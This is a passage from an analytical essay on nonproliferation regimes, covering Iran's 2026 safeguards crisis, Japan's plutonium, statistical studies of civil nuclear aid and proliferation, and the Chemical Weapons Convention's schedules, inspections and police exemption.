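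By February 2026, satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran declined. Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Later attacks damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

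The heaviest fighting ended in April, but the two sides were still exchanging fire in November. Since the second war began, inspectors have visited Bushehr twice, in June and September, but none of Iran's other declared facilities. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first war, and the agency does not know exactly where it is. On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", in a document quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This means the agency does not know whether Iran has diverted the uranium, not that it has found Iran moved it to a weapons site. In October Grossi had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

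### The referral and Iran's legal defence

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board delayed reporting Iran for 15 months to leave room for diplomacy. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that the delay had achieved nothing, since Iran had allowed no access in the latest reporting period (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board agreed to report Iran for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

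In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the IAEA Board of Governors that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them in wartime. He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which deal with impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. He added that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" in Iran and had itself stopped inspecting for safety reasons.

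The defence is strongest for tunnels and halls that may be bombed again. It is weaker for the written report Iran owes the agency on the damaged plants and their uranium, because officials can write it without sending anyone into a tunnel. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof of diversion if the agency cannot verify that none has occurred.

But an attacker could also use a report on the uranium's location to choose targets. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes, and the State Department has offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Vaynman and Volpe's argument that nuclear inspections put few other secrets at risk holds only while nobody is trying to destroy the programme. In 2026, the location of Iran's stock is a military secret, and the disclosure problem is as severe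 as it would be for a missile base.

### The debate on leaving

On 28 March 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, although parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). The bill would also repeal the law implementing the 2015 deal and endorse cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly states. Its sponsors evidently still wanted the exchange of nuclear technology that Article IV promises, but from other partners. A spokesman for parliament's national security committee said that the treaty "has brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from nuclear powers (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*).

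Lawmakers submitted another bill after the September referral. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports that the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, reaffirmed the policy of not building nuclear weapons but called withdrawal a possible response to threats. On 13 November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument in Iranian society and its circles of power. Two days later, a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026). Iran was still a member of the treaty on 23 November, when, according to the Russian magazine Profile, another senior lawmaker, Ebrahim Azizi, said that the exit bills were registered and that deputies had the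 will to pass them.

### Two accounts of what went wrong

Iran's critics hold that the exemption protected its option to build a nuclear weapon, and considerable evidence supports them. Iran had an undeclared programme, hid what remained of it, and then developed the skills, machines and material needed for a bomb in declared plants. The strongest single piece of evidence is the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because no reactor in Iran used it and producing it completed nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

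Hedging explains Iran's restraint better than a concealed decision to make a bomb. A government that only wanted cover for a bomb would not have shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, or kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the nuclear deal. It would hardly have gone more than two years without producing weapon-grade material when it could have done so in about a fortnight. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran also tended to increase enrichment after sanctions or sabotage, which suggests that it wanted something to bargain with as well as an option to build.

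Iran says instead that attacks on safeguarded sites destroyed the treaty's value to a member. The timing suggests that the attacks did cause the loss of access. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, and inspections stopped on the day the bombs fell. IAEA members had declared in 1985 and 1990 that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that such attacks were "taboo" (IAEA (2026)), but neither the Board nor the Security Council penalised the attackers. Najafi argues in Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* that institutions which stay silent cannot expect commitment from their members. A government deciding whether to declare a new plant has reason to take this argument seriously.

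The attacks cannot explain Iran's earlier conduct. Iran concealed uranium in 1991, cleaned up suspect sites after 2019 and gave up the Additional Protocol in 2021. It also threatened to leave the treaty in January 2020, five years before anyone bombed Natanz. The claim that the treaty is worthless also fails to explain why Iran has stayed in it through two wars. The only plant Iran has opened to inspectors since February 2026 runs on Russian fuel, which Russia may supply only under safeguards, so the Article IV bargain still works in this one case.

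The critics explain the years up to June 2025 better than Iran does, but Iran's account of the collapse that followed is stronger. Faster detection would not have prevented the crisis, since inspectors knew the size of Iran's enriched uranium stock to within a few kilograms. Only the 2015 deal had ever prohibited a stock of that size. If Iran now withdraws from the NPT, its safeguards agreement will lapse, but it has already shut inspectors out of every site where they last saw enriched uranium of military value. Formal withdrawal would add little to Iran's freedom from inspection and could end its fuel supply for the Bushehr reactor.

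## Japan and the statistical record

India, Iraq, North Korea and Iran are the best-known nuclear cases because something went wrong in each. They cannot show how often civil nuclear programmes lead to weapons, because they leave out the countries where nothing went wrong. The most important of these is Japan, which has built enrichment and reprocessing plants and owns far more separated plutonium than any other state without nuclear weapons, but has never made a bomb.

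### Japan's plutonium

Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. On signing, its government declared that it would not accept safeguards on worse terms than other members received, with the western European countries in mind, which had their own inspectorate, Euratom. This is a fairly clear case of a capable state tying its membership to the treatment of its civil industry, although some politicians in the governing party also wanted to keep a weapons option.

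Japan has little fuel of its own, so its planners wanted to recycle the fuel they imported. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that a tonne of used fuel yields about 100 kilograms of MOX, a mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, and about 130 kilograms of reprocessed uranium fuel. The plan has gone badly. A reactor designed to reuse plutonium failed, and utilities have restarted only 15 of the country's 54 reactors since the 2011 Fukushima disaster, according to an AP report carried in Antena 3's *Japonia a repornit cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*. The large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is still unfinished after repeated delays (nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026)).

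Japan has plutonium that it cannot use quickly. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the stock at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 21.7 tonnes in Britain, 12.8 in France and 9.9 in Japan. In July 2018 the government adopted a policy of reducing the stock. The stock was 45.7 tonnes at the end of that year (The Japan Times, 2019), so it fell by 1.3 tonnes over the next seven years. In 2025 Japan separated no plutonium and loaded no new plutonium fuel into a reactor.

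The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, and by that measure the plutonium held in Japan is enough for more than 1,200 bombs. Dai Huaicheng, secretary general of a Chinese arms control association, says Japan's whole stock could make several thousand warheads (1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*). His figure is consistent with the size of the total stock, but more than three-quarters of it is in Europe, and Britain and France would be very unlikely to ship it to Japan if Japan were building bombs. The plutonium is also of lower quality than weapons designers prefer, though it would still explode.

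In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this "broader conclusion" only for states that apply the Additional Protocol, because the conclusion covers undeclared activities as well as declared material. Japan's accounts for 2025 show that its operators track plutonium closely. At the reprocessing plants, the measured quantity was 3.2 kilograms less than the recorded quantity, out of about 3,800 kilograms. The Cabinet Office attributes the difference to causes such as measurement error and plutonium sticking to equipment.

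But those plants separated no plutonium that year. Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes a year, and at that rate a measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant must therefore supplement weighing with cameras, seals and sensors inside the process. Japan's clean record is good evidence of past compliance, but its fuel cycle has never run at full scale.

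### Hedge or waste problem?

Some Japanese officials have described the civil nuclear programme as a hedge. In 1969 a Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical ability to make nuclear weapons, whether or not it joined the NPT. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that civilian reactors gave Japan a tacit deterrent because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that in July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for an end to the taboo on debating the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan does not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them on its territory.

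Other explanations for Japan's restraint are at least as plausible. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) lists the American alliance, public opposition and the norms of the NPT, but admits that their effects are hard to separate. A secret government study of 1968–70 concluded that a small arsenal would isolate Japan without making it safer. Public opposition is still active. In November 2026, campaigners gave the Defence Ministry 47,000 signatures against nuclear-powered submarines and a planned revision of national security documents (Rahman, 2026, *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments*).

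Miller adds that Japan's nuclear industry, whose plants make a bomb technically possible, has also become a lobby against building one. Japanese utilities need foreign uranium, and a weapons programme would probably cut off their supply. After North Korea's test in 2006, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb because it might endanger their plans for reprocessing.

The accounts are compatible, since a utility may build a plant for fuel and a diplomat may value it as a hedge. The size of the plutonium stock does not show why Japan accumulated it, and a government that wanted plutonium mainly for weapons would not leave most of it in Europe, as Japan does. Japan also has a practical reason to continue reprocessing, because the cooling pools at its power stations are almost 80 per cent full and it has no permanent site for used fuel. The capability is real, but the evidence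 that hedging drove the programme consists of one planning paper and some politicians' remarks.

### Civil assistance and the bomb

Japan is no more representative than Iran. Political scientists have compared all countries over several decades to find out what usually happens. Their results disagree, mainly because their studies measure different things.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann studied agreements in which one government promises another civil nuclear help. He found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and, eventually, to acquire a bomb, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. This is probably because a government with trained engineers and working laboratories can expect a bomb to take less money and time, so it may start a weapons programme in response to a threat that would not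 have justified starting from nothing. In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear power were still associated with weapons programmes.

Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, published a book that year that blamed a much narrower kind of help. He called it sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. The disagreement matters for treaty drafters because, if Fuhrmann is right, almost any civil exchange under Article IV carries some risk, whereas if only sensitive assistance matters, a treaty could promise reactors and training freely as long as it restricted a few technologies.

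Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle from the IAEA, whose job is to prevent proliferation. The aid may not have caused this, since a government that already wanted a bomb would have good reason to request projects on uranium rather than on crops or cancer.

### Energy programmes and the bomb

Miller looked specifically at power stations. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and as pursuing nuclear weapons if it had taken serious steps such as a cabinet decision or work on technology with no other use. By these definitions, 28 countries had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Only five began an energy programme first and a weapons programme later: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan.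 Even these are doubtful examples. Only Argentina had a reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb. Iran had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began.

He then compared how often weapons programmes began, using data for every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. The table gives his rates and the number of programmes they imply.

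| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly rate with one | Yearly rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% (1 programme in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

The second definition more than doubles the rate, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which might explain both the reactors and the weapons programmes. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, combining three measures of energy programmes with three sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with slightly fewer weapons programmes in seven of the models, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. Among the models that controlled for wealth and industry, the one least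 favourable to his argument had an energy programme raising the odds of pursuing a weapon by 40 per cent, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by seven.

The weakness of this result is the small number of cases. All these models rely on about 15 decisions to pursue a bomb, of which at most four came from countries with energy programmes. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the raw comparison in the second row runs from odds a fifth lower to odds eight times higher. Miller acknowledges that his tests have little statistical power, but replies that a large effect should still have produced large positive estimates. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks reactors lead straight to bombs, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

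Miller also compared the countries that were already trying to build a nuclear weapon. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight without one (38 per cent). The size of the gap depends on how North Korea is classified. Miller counts it as having no energy programme because it hid its reactors for years and never connected them to power lines. If he had counted it as having one, the success rates would have been 50 per cent with a programme and 29 per cent without.

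Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings conflict less than their titles suggest. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which Miller counts as having pursued weapons without an energy programme. Where the agreement came before the weapons programme, the same country is evidence for both Fuhrmann's finding that civil assistance is dangerous and Miller's finding that power stations are not. Both can be right if the danger lies in training, research reactors and laboratories, which a country can obtain without generating electricity.

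### Why reactors might restrain a government

Miller thinks power reactors do make a bomb technically easier, but that two political effects cancel this out. One is that intelligence agencies watch energy programmes closely, because they require constant foreign purchases and visible sites. He examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent if it did not. Iraq, which had no energy programme, was one of the countries underestimated. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb would depend on buying a large reactor, preferably for power. Iraq instead turned to secret enrichment.

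American analysts were more suspicious of countries with reactors, but not much better informed about them. They overestimated programmes in those countries 48 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent elsewhere, and were right only about a third of the time in both groups. Suspicion can still deter, and the United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was pursuing a weapon, against 9 per cent for other countries pursuing one.

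The other effect is dependence, because a country that loses its foreign fuel may lose much of its electricity. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting favoured accepting American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's power and Washington controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though they also feared losing American military protection.

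Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly as a foundation for a bomb, expecting plutonium as a by-product of electricity. By the early 1960s its engineers had found that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense. Those reactors came with inspections and produced plutonium less suited to weapons, so the civil programme became an obstacle to building a bomb. The United States kept the price of the fuel low to encourage countries to choose such reactors.

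Miller calls Sweden, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea easy cases for his argument because all were friendly to the United States. The restraint failed elsewhere. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that made bomb material, and its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when other interests came first. American leverage has also shrunk. By 2017 American companies had won only four of the contracts for the 60 or so reactors then under construction. A Russian or Chinese supplier could apply the same pressure only if its government wanted to.

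### Selection effects

All these studies compare countries that chose civil nuclear technology with countries that did not choose it or that suppliers refused. This selection effect can distort the findings in either direction.

A government that wants a weapon may seek civil help first, as Sweden did. The assistance then precedes the weapons programme without causing it, and a study like Fuhrmann's will make civil aid look more dangerous than it is. Weapons programmes might also lead countries to build power stations, and Miller tries to limit this problem by measuring reactors one year before a weapons programme begins. But a government can want a bomb for many years before its cabinet makes the formal decision used to date the programme, so the one-year gap does not remove the bias.

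Suppliers also choose their customers. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examines more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that suppliers use them to strengthen political relationships. It finds very little evidence that non-proliferation norms decide who gets help. If suppliers favour their allies, many recipients already have a powerful protector and less need for a bomb, which makes energy programmes look safer than they are. In Miller's data, countries with energy programmes are more likely to have nuclear-armed allies. He controls for alliances, but he cannot fully control for how much a government privately wants a weapon. Suppliers may also refuse the riskiest buyers. Miller found only one country, Libya, where outside pressure prevented a power reactor, and Libya had already started a weapons programme.

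The studies provide useful limits on how large the effect could be. They provide much weaker evidence about what causes it, because researchers cannot assign reactors to countries at random and observe which ones build nuclear weapons.

### Latency as an outcome

Counting only the countries that acquired nuclear weapons misses those that stopped just short. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) compiled a data set of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the facilities that give a state nuclear latency. By Miller's count, it includes 21 countries that developed such plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of these had energy programmes. Japan is one of them, as are Germany, Brazil, Iran and South Korea. In Miller's tables, Japan counts as a success because it never pursued a weapon, yet its plants give it an option to build one that most countries lack.

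Latency may benefit a state even if it never builds a weapon. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that a state can use it to extract concessions by offering to stop short of a bomb. Other states must believe both its threat to build one and its promise to stop. They will doubt the threat if the state has too little technology, and the promise if it is very close to a bomb. Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) argues that latency can also deter an attack, because the victim might respond by building a weapon.

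*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) weighs the benefits of nuclear latency against the hostile attention it can attract, which can include military attack. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, many of the nuclear programmes that other states attacked were nominally peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. Israel bombed Iraq's safeguarded Osirak reactor in 1981. Iran had material to bargain with, but its latency did not prevent the bombing of its declared enrichment plants in 2025.

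Miller concedes that latency is an imperfect outcome, but points out that a country with only latent capability cannot start a nuclear war. He also thinks several of these countries stopped where they did because they feared sanctions. If so, the civil exemption that let them approach a weapon also gave them something to lose by building one.

### How much risk, and from which technologies

Without an energy programme, a typical country had about a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, or about 6 per cent over 30 years. In Miller's least favourable estimate with economic controls, an energy programme raises the odds by 40 per cent, which brings the 30-year figure to about 8 per cent. If that estimate is as imprecise as the raw comparison, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 23 per cent. Power reactors therefore probably add little risk on average,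 but the data are also consistent with an increase that would worry a neighbour.

The average also covers countries with very different levels of risk. A country that has a nuclear-armed ally and relies on imported fuel has less reason to want a bomb and more to lose by building one. The risk is higher where a government feels threatened, has no protector and can do without foreign suppliers. India and Pakistan largely fit this description, and South Africa came to fit it as it grew more isolated.

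Enrichment and reprocessing plants are more dangerous than power reactors because they can supply material for a bomb and reduce a country's dependence on imported fuel. The Carnegie Endowment calls them the technical chokepoint on the way to a bomb, and the United States has tried to keep them even from close allies. They attract even closer scrutiny than reactors because they rarely make economic sense for a small energy programme. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking exports of such plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them.

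Miller advises the United States not to demand in its agreements that reactor buyers renounce both technologies, because buyers can go to Russia instead and Washington then loses its influence over their fuel. This makes sense for a single supplier facing competition, but it is a weaker argument against a rule that all suppliers adopt together, since buyers would then have no other supplier.

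## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

Chemical and biological weapons have no technical chokepoint like enrichment or reprocessing. The chemical industry makes many ingredients of poison gas in bulk for pesticides, plastics and dyes, and a vaccine laboratory may grow the same bacteria as a weapons laboratory. Negotiators could hardly ban the substances outright, so both conventions rely on a purpose test.

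The two conventions set nearly the same test but have very different arrangements for enforcing it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has several hundred staff and inspects commercial plants around the world. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office in Geneva and no inspectors.

### Purposes not prohibited

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the OPCW, defines toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) as chemical weapons unless they are intended for "purposes not prohibited". These purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement.

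Intentions are hard to inspect, as India's nuclear suppliers discovered in 1974. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore applies its exemption only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Inspectors can check this by comparing the contents of a factory's storage tanks with its order book.

The test also covers unlisted chemicals. The convention's three lists, called schedules, only determine what must be declared and inspected. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, that family of chemicals was on none of the lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020. A listed weapon can also have a lawful use. One of the nitrogen mustards in Schedule 1 is a cancer drug.

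### The schedules and their thresholds

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have little or no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make on a large scale. The table gives the annual amounts at which a plant must declare its activity and becomes open to routine inspection.

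| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams (any amount for protective work) | All declared sites |
| Schedule 2, most toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
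| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also limits each country to one tonne of its chemicals in total, held only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection. In Schedule 2, the drug-like incapacitant BZ has much lower thresholds than the other toxic chemicals, at 1 kilogram for declaration and 10 kilograms for inspection.

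For Schedule 2, declaration starts at one-tenth of the inspection level (UK government, 2025), so the OPCW learns about a plant well before it is large enough to inspect. The last row of the table covers plants that handle no listed chemicals. These plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities" (UK government, 2016). A pesticide plant, for example, might be able to make a nerve agent the following year.

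### Thiodiglycol

The OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014) lists uses for thiodiglycol in inks, dyes, textiles, cosmetics, plastics, photography and arthritis drugs. Thiodiglycol is also one chemical step from mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. A chart in the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas to show how the schedules relate. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, and a common industrial reagent used to convert thiodiglycol into mustard gas is in Schedule 3.

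Before the convention, export law was the main barrier to misuse. The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) took its title from a trade magazine advertisement for the chemical, a poison gas ingredient. Soon afterwards, American prosecutors charged two men over sales from Alcolac, a Baltimore manufacturer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*, investigators believed that false export declarations and sham companies had helped 90 tons reach Iran and more than 500 tons reach Iraq through Jordan. Both countries were then at war and widely believed to be using gas. Alcolac said it had not known where the chemical was going, but the Arms Control Association reports that it was convicted of breaking export law in 1989. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted one of the two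 men, Frans van Anraat, of complicity in Iraqi war crimes.

The convention would have made that trade harder to hide. A plant like Alcolac's must now report how much thiodiglycol it made, used and exported, and for what purposes. Its government reports exports by country, and importing governments report their imports the same way, so a shipment that only the exporting country declares will leave a gap in the figures. Such gaps are common and usually innocent, because countries record trade differently. Since 2000 the convention has also barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

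An ink manufacturer that uses nine tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor, in a year must declare it but is not subject to routine inspections. Iraq bought hundreds of tonnes for its war with Iran, so the inspection threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop an army from building a stockpile. It offers much less protection against small groups, a threat the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves mainly to national police and export officials.

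### Inside a commercial plant

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for inspecting Schedule 2 plants. The OPCW chooses sites so that the date of an inspection is hard to predict, gives at least 48 hours' notice, and stays for no more than 96 hours unless the host government agrees to an extension. No site receives more than two routine inspections a year. Inspectors check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons.

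Inspectors trace the chemical through the plant. They may examine where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reaction vessels, the outside of the vessels, the control equipment, the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They compare their observations with the company's records and take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. A firm that bought far more thiodiglycol than it needed to make its ink would have to explain where the rest went.

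Companies worried that inspectors would carry away their recipes and customer lists. The convention's confidentiality annex has the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors concentrate on the declared plant, and if they ask to see the rest of the site, the host can use "managed access". This includes removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and limiting sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors don't learn what else a sample contains. India's National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, says it treats inspection reports as highly protected documents.

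These protections limit verification. When the United States ratified the convention in 1997, the Senate insisted that no sample leave American territory for analysis, and Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Routine inspections are also infrequent. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year across nearly 5,000 sites liable to inspection, an average of about one visit per site every 20 years. It visits Schedule 2 plants more often than average and most makers of unlisted chemicals less often.

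A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested one, even over sites that governments openly suspected. A government that requests one risks finding nothing, revealing its intelligence sources and inviting a similar demand in return.

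### Why industry supported the treaty

The American chemical industry lobbied for ratification, although its plants would be inspected. Cases like Alcolac's had embarrassed it, and large companies made very little money from the chemicals most useful for weapons. Industry representatives had also advised the negotiators since the 1980s and taken part in trial inspections, so they had some influence over the rules on secrecy.

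American chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States had stayed out, the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members would have applied to them, and their trade association estimated that about $600 million a year in exports was at risk. The civilian-use exemption let companies in member states keep their business, and the trade ban added a penalty for companies elsewhere, which stood to lose some of theirs.

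It also helped that the convention, unlike the NPT, applies the same rule to all members, who must destroy their stocks. India, which had refused the NPT as discriminatory, joined the chemical treaty from the start and declared a stockpile of mustard gas that it had previously denied having. This is good evidence that equal treatment matters to legitimacy, though India could give up chemical weapons more easily because it had a nuclear option. The convention has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Egypt is among the few countries outside it, and links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, a concern that no industrial exemption would address.

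### The compliance record

Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of them in July 2023. No routine inspection is publicly known to have found a commercial plant supplying a weapons programme. Inspections may deter diversion, or governments that want chemical weapons may make them elsewhere.

The known violations support the second explanation. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But its declaration was incomplete, and investigators later held its air force responsible for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. After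 President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let the OPCW begin looking for what was left.

Syria built its chemical arsenal before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its sarin is weak evidence about the civilian-use exemption. Its use of chlorine is more relevant. Cities need chlorine to purify water, and it is on none of the convention's schedules, so Syria could lawfully own any amount it could justify by civilian need. Dropping it on people clearly violated the purpose test, but inspectors could not have objected to the chlorine before someone put it in a bomb.

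Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. Britain blamed it for the 2018 Salisbury attack, and several Western governments blamed it for poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. An assassin needs only a few grams, and a state may lawfully hold far more to test gas masks and antidotes. Routine inspections of industry would not reveal a programme producing such small amounts.

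### The police exemption

Governments wanted their police to keep tear gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It separately bans riot control agents as a method of warfare, because soldiers under attack may not know which gas they are breathing and may retaliate with a deadlier one. A riot control agent must not be listed in the convention's schedules, and its effects must disappear soon after exposure. Chloropicrin, a soil fumigant once used as a tear gas, does not qualify because it is listed in Schedule 3.

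The word "including" caused disagreement because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Some lawyers think it was meant to allow executions by lethal injection. Others think it allows police to use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 if the type and quantity suit the task.

On 23 October 2002 Chechen gunmen seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Three days later Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building and stormed it. They killed all the gunmen, but about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol and the poor medical care that followed. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, an opioid anaesthetic. British scientists who tested survivors' clothing and urine later identified two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil.

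Russia could argue that the gunmen had explosives and that most of the hostages survived. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that using the gas was not disproportionate in itself, but held that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly. The court applied human rights law, so its judgment did not settle whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the gas to be used.

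Critics of incapacitating agents argue that a dose strong enough to disable everyone in a room quickly will probably kill some of them. An anaesthetist can adjust the dose for one patient and monitor their breathing, but the amount of an aerosol people inhale depends on where they are, and the same amount affects a child more than a large adult. Critics also worry that police programmes would give armies a lawful reason to develop new drugs, stockpile them and design ways to spread them. This is hedging in the sense used for nuclear programmes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is poorly equipped to detect it. Members must name the chemicals they hold for riot control but need not report the quantities, and they need not declare incapacitants held for other police work if the chemicals are not on the convention's schedules.

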